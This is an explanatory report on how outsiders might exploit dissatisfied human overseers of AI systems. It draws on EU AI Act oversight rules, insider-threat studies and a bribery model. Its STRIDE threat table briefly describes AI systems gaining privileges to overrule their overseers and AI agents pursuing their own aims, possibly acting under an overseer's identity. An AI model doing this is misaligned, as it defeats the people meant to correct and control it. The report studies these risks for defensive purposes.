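# How dissatisfied staff can open human oversight of AI to outside attack

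## Human oversight of AI and the people it relies on

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people monitor an AI system in use and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. An overseer is anyone whose job includes this work. A doctor who can reject an AI system's diagnosis is an overseer, and so is a factory worker who can press a button to stop an AI-controlled robot. Ethical guidelines in many countries call for human oversight, and European Union law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk.

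Most research on human oversight of AI deals with honest failure, such as when an overseer trusts a machine too much and misses its mistakes. But overseers are also worth attacking, because they hold power over systems that other people may want to influence. A newer and much less studied claim is that trouble inside an organisation helps such attacks succeed, above all when an employee feels badly treated or unrecognised. The work that deals directly with AI overseers is mostly conceptual or legal, and it contains no observations of dissatisfied overseers under attack.

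### What an overseer does

A hospital might use an AI system to read chest scans and sort the waiting list by urgency. A radiologist compares each reading with the scan and with what she knows about the patient, then either accepts or changes it. If the readings as a whole start to look wrong, she can switch the system off and go back to sorting by hand.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) broadly describes oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what it does by intervening while it runs, reversing a faulty decision or adjusting its settings. The hope is that people handle unusual cases better than software does and bring in social and ethical considerations the software lacks.

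Whether people deliver on that hope is disputed. Sterz and colleagues recount that Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world, found repeated calls for human discretion, and criticised the lack of evidence that people can reliably provide what such policies expect. One well-known problem is automation bias, the habit of relying on a system's output instead of looking properly. It gets worse when the system is good, because the overseer can then quite rationally attend to something else. But some operators have been documented catching a system's errors. Because the record is mixed, the harm a disloyal overseer does should be compared with what an ordinary, loyal and somewhat inattentive overseer achieves, not with perfect oversight.

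### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues see oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which means that the radiologist's actions have to change what the system does or what happens because of it. How much power is enough depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the maker. A stop button that does not work and an override that the hospital ignores by default give the radiologist no causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call them pseudo-options.

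She also has to know when to act and what her action would do. They call this epistemic access and define it as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". It covers what the system is doing, which risks are close, which interventions exist and what each would do. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but expertise in the subject helps. An experienced physician, for example, is more likely to notice that a diagnosis is wrong.

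Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can take this away. Boredom can too. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer has lost self-control in this sense, even though she is awake and well. A fast reaction can still be a real decision on this account, as when a worker slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague.

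Last, the overseer has to want to do the job for its proper purpose. She can lack fitting intentions because she has lost her motivation or has a conflicting interest. The worst case is ill intent, where she uses the position to create the risks it exists to reduce. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides the results whenever the system ranks people of colour highly.

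The conditions can be met to different degrees, and the definitions don't specify how much is enough, because a stop button on a robot and a review of loan applications have different requirements. This vagueness is reasonable in a definition that has to fit many jobs, but it means two people can apply the definition to the same hospital and disagree.

By these definitions, effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, whatever she wants to happen. This distinguishes cases that look identical from outside, such as two in which the radiologist marks an urgent scan as routine. If somebody fed her false information, she lacked epistemic access and is not responsible in that respect. If she was bribed instead, she is fully responsible, but the patient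 is no better protected.

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder human oversight, some of which relate to job satisfaction. Motivation and good job design usually support epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, while exhaustion usually weakens them. None of these three factors affects causal power, so a radiologist who has stopped caring about her work can still log in, override the system and switch it off. This is the basic reason an unhappy overseer is a security issue as well as a staffing one.

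Sterz and colleagues add that a badly designed job can lead to counterproductive work behaviour, meaning employee conduct that works against the organisation, from neglect of duties to sabotage. In their examples, which are mild, one overseer makes no effort to understand what the system is doing and another overrides its outputs to feel needed. They draw on general work psychology and have no data on overseers, and they acknowledge that parts of the mapping from factors to conditions need considerable empirical research.

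*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and theories of work design, applies the same conditions to the everyday experience of the job. It suggests that designers may be unable to stop a person with ill intentions, but that motivating and satisfying work could make appropriate intentions more likely. This is a plausible hypothesis about ordinary motivation, but it leaves open how a satisfied overseer would respond to a large bribe.

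### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop a system) to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider will build some of them into the system, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) will put others in place.

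Article 14 also lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

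A companion provision, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Of the four conditions, the list covers knowledge and power well and self-control in part. Sterz and colleagues observe that fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent" in the legal text, which deals with actions and not with motives. Their 2024 comparison still holds because the 2026 amendments did not change Article 14. They point out that the Act's penalties create a strong incentive to comply, but those penalties fall mainly on providers and deployers, and an overseer with a grudge against her employer may not mind if it is fined. A hospital can therefore give its radiologist everything on the list without knowing whether she still wants to use it.

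Article 14 requires a second overseer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the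 Act, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I.

The radiologist's system would probably belong to the later group, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Two further provisions could weaken or delay her protection. For AI in such products, the European Commission can limit specific requirements, potentially including Article 14, where the product's own legislation gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. A system already on the market when the duties begin is also exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Much human oversight in the EU will therefore rest for some years on older law and on what organisations choose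 to do.

### How outsiders can attack an overseer

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or partner with authorised access or inside knowledge. Insiders include the radiologist, the technician who maintains the scan-reading system, and a contractor who left last year and remembers how the checks work. An outsider is a person, criminal group, company or state without authorised access that wants to influence or harm the organisation. An outsider who wants to change what the AI system does can attack the software or act through the people around it.

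Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating people into giving access or taking an action. Deception about the system or the situation damages epistemic access. The radiologist then acts in good faith on false beliefs and may never learn that anything went wrong. Bribery means offering somebody money or another advantage to act against their duty. It damages fitting intentions, because it changes the radiologist's purpose while leaving her understanding intact.

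Coercion uses threats or force and damages the condition of self-control. Sterz and colleagues require that an overseer be free in her actions "in a relevant sense", and somebody who fears for her family is not. The classification is imperfect, though, because a person under threat can usually still intervene.

These attacks all leave the overseer's causal power over the AI system intact, because the attacker wants to use it. An outsider who only wanted to stop the hospital from overriding its AI system could cut the network connection. An attacker tries to reach the radiologist because her override works.

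### Where the claim about dissatisfied employees comes from

In September 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (the national cybersecurity agency) and its co-authors published the first version of a paper on the security of human oversight. Two of the co-authors had also worked on the four conditions. The first version lists eleven attack vectors, or ways somebody could attack human oversight. In the discussion, the agency and its co-authors suggest that counterproductive work behaviour may make outside attacks more effective, "for example, if an attacker targets a dissatisfied employee". They do not test the idea and leave it to future work.

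The remark could mean several things. A dissatisfied radiologist might accept a bribe that she would once have refused. She might become careless and fall for a deceptive message. Or she might already have stopped doing some routine check, leaving a gap that benefits an outsider who has never heard of her. Each reading suggests a different defence, and evidence for one reading does little to support the others.

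The revised version instead models human oversight as an IT application, with login points, levels of privilege and assets that need protection. The assets include the four conditions as well as confidentiality, integrity and availability, the usual goals of computer security. The model also includes managers, whose authority gives them a way into the oversight system. The agency and its co-authors then go through the threats with STRIDE, an established checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

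| STRIDE category | What it means for human oversight | Conditions damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody acts under the overseer's identity, for example after social engineering | Self-control |
| Tampering | Somebody alters the AI system, its training data or its inputs | Epistemic access |
| Repudiation | A person or an AI system carries out forbidden operations, helped by weak tracking of who did what | Fitting intentions (bribery); self-control (coercion); epistemic access and sometimes causal power (misuse of the AI system, or misbehaviour by it) |
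| Information disclosure | Somebody reads confidential data | None directly; the loss is to confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Somebody makes the oversight system or its network unusable | Epistemic access, causal power |
| Elevation of privilege | The AI system gains rights that let it overrule the overseer | Causal power |

In the revised version, the attackers in this scheme include AI agents that pursue their own aims and might, for instance, act under an overseer's identity.

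Some of the classifications are debatable. If an outsider steals the radiologist's login, the agency and its co-authors count this as a loss of her self-control, since the system records the outsider's actions as hers. But she still decides freely what she does, so it seems more natural to say that she has lost exclusive hold of her causal power. Bribery and coercion also fit a little awkwardly under repudiation. Repudiation concerns whether anyone can trace a forbidden operation afterwards, which is useful to ask but has little to do with why an overseer agreed to it.

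Bribery is the only attack in the scheme that damages fitting intentions. The revised version no longer includes the paragraph about counterproductive work behaviour and the dissatisfied employee. Neither the paragraph's presence in the first version nor its removal is evidence about whether the claim is true. The revised version also lacks the numbers that would help to settle the matter. It is a theoretical analysis of an abstract system, and the agency and its co-authors leave practitioners to estimate how easy each attack is and how much harm it could do. They describe their list of defences, which runs from staff training to encryption, as a minimum.

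### The claims that need testing

The remark about the dissatisfied employee combines claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

One claim is that grievances raise the risk that an insider causes harm. Testing this requires comparing staff who have a grievance with similar staff who don't. Counting how many known offenders had a grievance is not enough, because many employees who never harm anyone have grievances too. The comparison also has to separate small harms, such as slack checking, from grave ones, such as sabotage.

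The further claim that outsiders exploit grievances requires evidence that they seek out dissatisfied staff or have more success when they approach them. An angry employee may act alone or be the one who makes contact. Outsiders may also choose people for their access or debts, regardless of how those people feel about their manager.

The hardest claim to establish is that a dissatisfied insider and an outside attacker do more damage together than either does alone. Testing it requires a comparison with insiders who acted without help and outsiders who had no one inside. For the hospital, this would mean asking what an outsider gains from a resentful radiologist that the outsider could not get by deceiving a contented one, and what she could do with the outsider's help that she could not do with her own login on an ordinary night shift. Neither version of the German paper makes such a comparison.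 Most of the available evidence comes from espionage, fraud and sabotage by insiders with access to secrets, money or machinery, and it applies to AI overseers only as far as their jobs are similar.

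## How dissatisfaction at work leads to harm by insiders

Work psychologists have studied for decades whether employees who feel badly treated go on to harm their employer. Their evidence comes from factories, restaurants, offices and banks, not from people who oversee AI. It is fairly good on small harms such as slack work and petty theft. The evidence on sabotage is mostly case files, which show how some dissatisfied people came to attack an employer but not how likely they were to do so.

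### From unfair treatment to harmful conduct

People can feel wronged at work about more than money. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013), in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, pooled 493 independent samples and divided fairness at work into four kinds. Distributive justice concerns outcomes such as pay. Procedural justice concerns how managers reach a decision, including whether they are consistent and listen to the people affected. Interpersonal justice means respectful treatment, and informational justice means a truthful and adequate explanation. A hospital that pays its radiologist well can still offend her in the other three ways if it installs an AI system without consulting her, brushes off her objections and never explains why it bought the system.

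Several theories explain how employees respond to mistreatment. Equity theory holds that people who think they get too little for what they contribute will try to restore the balance. The radiologist might ask for a raise, check fewer scans or leave. According to social exchange theory, employees who are treated fairly feel that they owe something in return, and unfair treatment removes that sense of obligation. A simpler explanation is that injustice makes people angry. Someone who has spent all day being polite to a hostile manager may also have little self-restraint left.

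*Unbalanced, Unfair, Unhappy, or Unable*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), compared explanations for why employees mistreated by their leaders engage in counterproductive work behaviour. Its results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. By a common convention, 0.10 is weak, 0.30 moderate and 0.50 strong. Counterproductive work behaviour had a correlation of 0.51 with mistreatment by a leader and 0.49 with negative emotion. Its correlation was −0.31 with a sense of fair personal treatment, 0.24 with weakened self-restraint and −0.23 with a good exchange relationship.

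Colquitt and colleagues also found that measures of social exchange, such as trust, commitment and good relations with a manager, helped to explain why fairly treated employees perform better and help their colleagues, but not why unfairly treated employees misbehave. This suggests that such misbehaviour comes more from anger than from a calm calculation of what is owed. It is less certain that the unfair treatment comes first, because an employee who skips checks may provoke the harsh treatment that she later complains about.

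Sometimes one person does go through the stages in order. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) describes a technician who had come to dislike his job looking after a company's computers. He emailed his employer that he would do one unwanted task with "very little effort and no attention to detail". He wrote to a coworker that he might end up hitting the owner, and eventually resigned. The owner let him keep his email access as a paying customer. Several weeks later he deleted the firm's entire billing system and two of its databases.

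Most people who write angry emails about their job presumably never go as far as theft or sabotage. Withdrawal, theft and sabotage may also be alternatives as much as successive stages, since an employee who can easily find another job can leave instead of taking revenge.

### How strong the link is

In the studies that Colquitt and colleagues pooled, employees who felt more fairly treated engaged in less counterproductive work behaviour.

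| Kind of justice | Correlation with counterproductive work behaviour | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | −0.29 | 9 | 1,974 |
| Procedural | −0.28 | 30 | 6,455 |
| Distributive | −0.26 | 24 | 5,112 |
| Interpersonal | −0.24 | 10 | 2,043 |

These figures are corrected for measurement error. The raw correlations are a little weaker, from −0.20 to −0.23. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, which is about 6 to 8% for the corrected figures. That is respectable for something as messy as conduct at work, but most of the variation comes from other things, such as personality and opportunity.

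The four kinds are too close together to rank. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites an earlier meta-analysis that found a stronger correlation for distributive justice (−0.28) than for procedural justice (−0.22). The setting seems to matter more. For procedural justice, Colquitt and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.47 and −0.09 in 80% of settings, so in some workplaces unfair procedures probably hardly affect conduct.

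Colquitt and colleagues found little sign that employees aim their revenge at whoever wronged them. The fairness of a supervisor's procedures correlated about as strongly with conduct against the organisation (−0.26) as the fairness of the organisation's own procedures did (−0.29). A rude or arbitrary head of department could therefore lead staff to act against the hospital even if its pay and policies are decent.

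### A pay cut in three factories

Correlations can't establish that unfairness causes harm, but a field study, *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), comes closer. Greenberg followed three factories in the American Midwest for 30 weeks. They belonged to the same company and made small mechanical parts, mostly for the aerospace and car industries. The company had lost two large contracts and, to avoid layoffs, cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the plants. Pay stayed the same at the third plant because the lost contracts did not affect the parts it made.

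Greenberg helped arrange for the two plants to hear about the cut in different ways, which were assigned at random. In Plant A, the company president met the staff for about 90 minutes. He expressed regret, showed charts of the company's cash flow, promised not to play favourites and answered questions for about an hour. In Plant B, a vice-president held a 15-minute meeting, mentioned the lost contracts without apologising, and offered to take one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

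Every week, headquarters staff who did not know the hypothesis calculated the percentage of stock missing after allowing for waste, sales and normal use. Greenberg treated this as the theft rate.

| Plant | Staff at the start | Pay | Explanation | Theft rate during the cut | Resignations during the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | Cut by 15% | Full and apologetic | 5.7% | 1 |
| B | 53 | Cut by 15% | Short and curt | 8.9% | 12 |
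| C | 66 | Unchanged | None needed | 3.7% | 0 |

Theft rates in the three plants differed significantly from one another during the cut, but not before or after it. During the cut, the theft rate was 5.2 percentage points higher in Plant B than in the plant with no cut, but only 2 points higher in Plant A. Almost a quarter of the staff still working in Plant B resigned during the ten-week cut.

Workers' answers to questionnaires on fairness only partly fit this result. On a scale from 20 to 90, the average score for fair pay fell from 57 to 40 in Plant B but only from 61 to 60 in Plant A, where theft also rose. If a sense of unfairness were the only cause, theft should not have risen in Plant A. Perhaps some workers needed the money, or resented the cut more than they admitted on the questionnaire.

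The design has other weaknesses, most of which Greenberg points out. Each treatment was used at only one plant, so any other difference at Plant B, such as a more relaxed attitude to stealing, could have contributed to the result. The company chose the comparison plant. The theft figures cover whole plants, so they can't show whether the people who felt most wronged were the ones stealing or had already left. The two explanations also differed in several ways, including the speaker's rank, so the study can't separate the effect of an apology from the effect of good information.

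Even so, the increase is hard to put down to coincidence, because it appeared with the pay cut, was much larger where the explanation was poor, and disappeared when normal pay returned. Laboratory work points in the same direction. *Stealing in the Name of Justice* (Greenberg, 1993) reports an experiment in which students did a task for payment. According to a short teaching note, 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, those who heard only a curt explanation of the pay rate were more likely to take more money than they were due.

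Other research on theft gives only mixed support to the idea that unhappy or underpaid people steal. *Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed staff at 18 fast-food restaurants where theft was already a problem. Staff views on how fair procedures were and how deviant theft is helped to explain how much theft they saw around them, but fair pay and job satisfaction did not. But the magazine strategy+business summarised a study in which employees who earned a dollar an hour more than others in the same job stole significantly less. That could reflect loyalty, but people with a better-paid job also have more to lose if they are caught.

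In all these studies, the harm was minor and the employees' jobs gave them the chance to do it. An overseer who feels ignored has a more private grievance than factory workers whose pay has been cut, and her employer may not realise there is anything to explain.

### What the sabotage cases contain

The best-known evidence on more serious harm comes from a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Keeney and colleagues examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider mainly wanted to sabotage an organisation or harm a particular person. They used investigative reports, court records and interviews to trace each incident back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea.

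In 92% of the cases, a particular event or series of events triggered the insider's actions. The most common was losing their job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Before the incident, 85% of the insiders held a grievance, nearly always about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases.

A wish for respect or acknowledgement appeared in only 12% of cases. This modestly supports the idea that unrecognised employees are the dangerous ones, although the categories of motive overlap. In one case, a city government passed over an employee for promotion to finance director, and he deleted files the day before the successful candidate started. His motive was revenge, but it plainly also involved recognition.

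Someone had earlier noticed worrying or inappropriate behaviour in 80% of the insiders, nearly always at work. Often this was only lateness, absence, arguments or poor performance. Just under a third of the insiders had a disciplinary record, and 58% had told others about their negative feelings or their interest in causing harm.

When they joined, 90% of the insiders received system administrator rights or other privileged access, but only 43% still had authorised access at the time of the incident. In 31% of cases, the employer had disabled the insider's access but the insider got in anyway. In the remaining 26%, the insider had left and the employer had failed to disable their access. Former staff and contractors made up 59% of the total.

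This limits what we can learn from the cases about overseers. A former administrator who still has a way into the network can delete files, but a radiologist's power to accept or reject readings normally ends when she leaves her job. The attackers most like overseers are the minority who were still employed and authorised when they attacked.

### Why the cases can't give the risk

Keeney and colleagues found that 85% of the saboteurs they studied had a grievance. They studied only people who had committed sabotage, so this figure can't be used to estimate how likely an aggrieved employee is to commit it.

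An invented example shows why. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of them commit sabotage, and four of those five had a grievance. If 2,000 employees have grievances, the sabotage rate is 4 in 2,000 among them and 1 in 8,000 among everybody else. Employees with grievances are then 16 times as likely to commit sabotage, even though 99.8% of them don't. If 8,000 employees have grievances, the rates are 4 in 8,000 and 1 in 2,000, which are the same. An investigator who read the five saboteurs' files would find four grievances in either case.

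Dismissals raise the same difficulty. Nearly half of the incidents followed the loss of a job, but companies often dismiss people, and very few of those dismissed later destroy a database.

Keeney and colleagues also left out incidents in which the insider mainly wanted money, information or property, so revenge will naturally be common among the remaining cases. They found their cases through press reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and they warn that organisations may keep other incidents quiet. A sample gathered this way would not include an overseer who let harmful decisions through unnoticed for a year.

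### A different picture in banks

The same project had already published a study of insiders in banking and finance, *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004). It examined 23 incidents from the same years, involving 26 insiders. Fifteen of the incidents were fraud, four were theft of intellectual property and four were sabotage, which shows how much the findings depend on which cases researchers collect.

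| | Sabotage study (Keeney and colleagues) | Banking study (Randazzo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge among the motives | 84% | 23% |
| Financial gain among the motives | Left out as a main motive | 81% |
| Others saw the insider as disgruntled | 57% | 19% |
| Worrying behaviour noticed beforehand | 80% | 27% |
| Technical job | 86% | 23% |
| Authorised access at the time | 43% | 78% |

The banking study's figure of 19% disgruntled conflicts with one of its footnotes. According to the footnote, there was information on only 16 of the 26 insiders, and nine of those 16 (56%) were disgruntled. Nine out of 26 would be 35%, so the two figures can't both be right. If the footnote is correct, the banking insiders for whom there was information were as likely to seem disgruntled as the saboteurs. If the 19% is correct, five insiders were disgruntled, or 31% of the 16. Missing information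 also affects the row on worrying behaviour, where 27% of all the insiders is 39% of those with information. The sabotage study generally leaves out cases with missing information, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

The difference in motive is too large for these caveats to explain. Most of the bank insiders wanted money. Randazzo and colleagues found that managers or colleagues considered only 15% of them difficult to manage, and one who committed credit card fraud was a well-paid and respected top salesman with ten years of outstanding service. One exception was a disgruntled employee who quit over the size of his annual bonus and left behind a program that deleted 10 billion files and cost his former employer about $3 million.

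In some ways, the insiders in the banking study resemble AI overseers more closely than those in the sabotage study do. They were mostly current staff with valid access and no technical job, and they did harm by misusing ordinary functions, for example by altering a credit record. An overseer who marks an urgent scan as routine would be doing the same sort of thing. If that comparison is fair, an organisation that watches only for angry people will miss many of the insiders it should worry about.

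### The critical path

Security practitioners have tried to find a common sequence in cases like these. The most influential attempt is the critical-path model, which Shaw and Sellers set out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). In this model, risk builds up in a person over time. The person starts with predispositions, such as earlier violations or risky social contacts, and then faces stressors at work or at home. Concerning behaviour follows, which the organisation ignores or handles badly. Some circumstances can also reduce the risk. The order is loose, and a clumsy response or heavy-handed monitoring can come early and act as a stressor itself. An overview from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, adds the "crime script", meaning how the insider carried out the act.

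One case that Keeney and colleagues describe fits the model fairly well. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer had built the company's computer network and run it by himself. The company was thriving, but his role in it had shrunk, and this stressor made him angry.

His concerning behaviour was both personal and technical. He treated his coworkers abusively. He also moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. The company dismissed him for the way he treated people. By then he had planted a program that deleted the only remaining copy of the software after he left. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 employees.

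Predisposition is harder to identify. His bullying might count, but the same conduct would then be both predisposition and concerning behaviour. The model is more helpful on timing. The dismissal can't have caused the sabotage on its own, because the program was already in place. The company could have talked to him when his role changed, and it should certainly have checked that it had another copy of its software before dismissing him. No outsider appears in this account, and he didn't need one because he had sole control over something the company could not do without.

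In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) looked for similar stages in the 30 of the 49 sabotage cases that had enough detail. All 30 insiders had personal predispositions and unmet expectations, such as a promotion or a bonus that never came. A stressful event had occurred in 97% of the cases, and supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour in 97%. The stressful events included reprimands and suspensions, so disciplining an angry employee can add to the anger.

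Figures this close to 100% are a little suspicious. Moore and colleagues count a wide range of things as signs of predisposition, from panic attacks and arrests to serious personality conflicts and poor personal hygiene. An analyst who has a list that long and knows the person went on to commit sabotage will usually find something. They write that predispositions explain why some insiders attack while coworkers in the same conditions do not, but to show this they would need to examine the coworkers. They acknowledge that their findings can't be generalised to other cases with any confidence.

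Training material can make the pattern look even tidier. CERT's workshop uses a fictional administrator. In *An Experience Using System Dynamics to Facilitate an Insider Threat Workshop*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues describe him as resentful because he expected recognition and control and lost both. The story is good for teaching and resembles the defence case, but a manager who knows only this story might conclude that hurt pride is nearly always the cause and overlook the contented employee who needs money.

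PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre for personnel security, calls the critical path a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model, which seems right. An investigator can use it to organise an account of what happened, and a manager can use it as a reminder that there were usually several chances to step in. Neither can use it to work out how likely a particular unhappy employee is to do harm.

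### What an overseer might resent

These findings apply to overseers only if their jobs cause similar grievances, which is plausible for two reasons. Successful oversight often has no visible result, so good work is easy to overlook. Overseers are also unusually likely to have objections ignored, because raising them is part of their job.

Pseudo-options are a good example. If a hospital ignores a radiologist's overrides by default, she also has a procedural grievance. If the hospital then blames her for a mistake she tried to correct, the outcome is unfair too. One of the bank insiders whom Randazzo and colleagues interviewed had a similar complaint. After his employer dismissed him, he wanted to show the managers that they should not have ignored his suggestions about computer security.

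The likely grievances vary widely between jobs. Somebody who rates an AI system's answers for a contractor might mind most about pay or how easily the client can end the contract. A remote operator of driverless vehicles might resent long, empty shifts. A safety researcher at an AI company might be very well paid but object to what the company is doing, which a raise would not fix. Surveys of general job satisfaction could miss this last kind of grievance, since a person can love the work but distrust the employer.

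Many people who work in prisons, policing and courts supervise others for a living, so research on them may be a better guide than research on factory workers. *The organizational justice effect among criminal justice employees* (2020) pooled 143 studies of such staff and found a sizeable relationship between fair treatment and outcomes at work. Those outcomes include attitudes and perceptions as well as behaviour, so the finding is more direct evidence that supervisors care about fairness than that unfair treatment makes them dangerous.

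### Neglecting the job and helping an outsider

*Investigation of the relationship between organizational cynicism and counterproductive work behaviors* separates minor misconduct against an organisation, such as leaving early or deliberately working slowly, from sabotage, theft and taking bribes. Many studies combine both kinds into one score, which will mostly reflect the minor kind because people leave early far more often than they take bribes. A correlation of −0.28 is therefore a decent reason to expect an unfairly treated radiologist to check her scans less carefully, but a poor reason to expect her to take a bribe.

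Careless checking is still a security problem because it makes an outsider's tampering with the readings more likely to go undetected. This interpretation of the German agency's remark about dissatisfied employees has the most support from work psychology.

*Unbalanced, Unfair, Unhappy, or Unable* reports a correlation of 0.37 between mistreatment and weakened self-restraint, which also gives some support to the idea that a resentful employee might fall for a deceptive message. But weakened self-restraint is not the same as gullibility, and she might equally become more suspicious of every request.

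The harm that dissatisfaction causes through neglect is also limited, since contented overseers can be inattentive too. In a department where nobody checks very carefully, dissatisfaction might cause almost no additional neglect.

Helping an outsider on purpose takes much more. She would have to be in contact with one, accept the risk of prosecution and act against patients who had nothing to do with her grievance. Anger at a head of department is a motive for hurting the hospital, but less obviously for hurting its patients.

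People can overcome this sort of obstacle by justifying the act to themselves. Greenberg mentions research on dock workers who regarded theft as "a morally justified addition to wages", owed to them by employers who exploited them. An overseer who saw a bribe the same way might find it easier to accept, particularly if the decision she was selling looked harmless. Even then, the grievance would be her excuse for taking the money but might not be her reason. In several of the banking cases, outsiders paid staff to change records, and Randazzo and colleagues concluded that most insiders in that study acted for financial gain.

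## Whether outsiders recruit dissatisfied staff or dissatisfied staff seek out outsiders

A dissatisfied employee who agrees to an outsider's approach is a recruited insider, and one who contacts the outsider first is a volunteer. Either case is collusion, meaning that an insider acts together with at least one other person.

Nobody has counted how often outsiders approach AI overseers, or how often overseers offer to help outsiders. The available figures come from American court cases on fraud, theft and sabotage, and from collections of espionage cases. They link grievances more clearly to staff volunteering than to outsiders recruiting them.

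### A simple model of bribery

Economists treat a bribe as an offer that the recipient weighs against what she could lose. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler argued that officials are harder to bribe when their job pays more than they could earn elsewhere, because they would lose the extra pay if dismissed. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analysed a firm in which a supervisor reports on a worker to the owner, and the worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. An overseer of an AI system is in a similar position, although the bribe is unlikely to come from the system she oversees.

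In a simple model built on this work, an insider accepts a bribe b if

b ≥ q(W + F) + m

Here q is the chance that she gets caught. W, the value of keeping her job, is how much better off she is in it than in the next best one. F is the penalty in money. The moral cost, m, is the payment it would take to make her do something she thinks is wrong if she were certain to get away with it. The right-hand side is her threshold, the smallest bribe she would take. The model assumes that she keeps the money even if she is caught.

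This example uses invented sums to compare a contented radiologist with a resentful colleague who would not much mind losing the job and thinks the hospital deserves any harm it suffers.

| | Contented | Resentful |
|---|---|---|
| Value of keeping the job (W) | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Penalty (F) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Moral cost (m) | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Threshold if the chance of being caught is 50% | $400,000 | $195,000 |
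| Threshold if the chance of being caught is 5% | $175,000 | $37,500 |

If she has a 50% chance of being caught, resentment lowers the threshold by $205,000, of which $130,000 comes from the lower moral cost and $75,000 from the less valuable job. If the chance is 5%, the job accounts for only $7,500, because she will probably keep it whatever she does. The lower chance may be closer to an overseer's situation, since a dishonest decision about a scan can look just like an honest mistake. If so, an overseer's conscience protects the hospital much more than her salary does, and a grievance that weakens her conscience is more dangerous than one that makes her value the job less.

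Some people also want revenge, which lowers their threshold by whatever the revenge is worth to them. If hurting the hospital is worth $250,000 to the resentful radiologist, her threshold at a 50% chance of being caught falls from $195,000 to minus $55,000, so she would act without anyone paying or asking her.

An outsider's money therefore changes the behaviour only of people whose threshold lies between zero and the most the outsider will pay. A moderate grievance can lower somebody's threshold into that range, and a very strong one can lower it below zero, so that she would act without being paid. She may then wreck something of no use to the outsider, or look for somebody who can help her do more damage.

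The model does not cover how the two people find each other. In the model, insiders also judge their chances correctly, but many of the spies described below plainly misjudged theirs.

### Recruitment and grievances in criminal cases

The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) gives figures for about 1,100 insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse. The cases come from the collection kept by CERT, the programme that worked on the sabotage and banking studies.

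Of these insiders, 238 (21.3%) colluded with at least one outsider. Outsiders recruited or induced 157 of them (14.0% of all the insiders). Another 61 colluded only with other insiders, 683 acted alone, and it is unknown whether 123 colluded with anyone. Excluding the unknown cases, about 24% colluded with an outsider and 70% acted alone.

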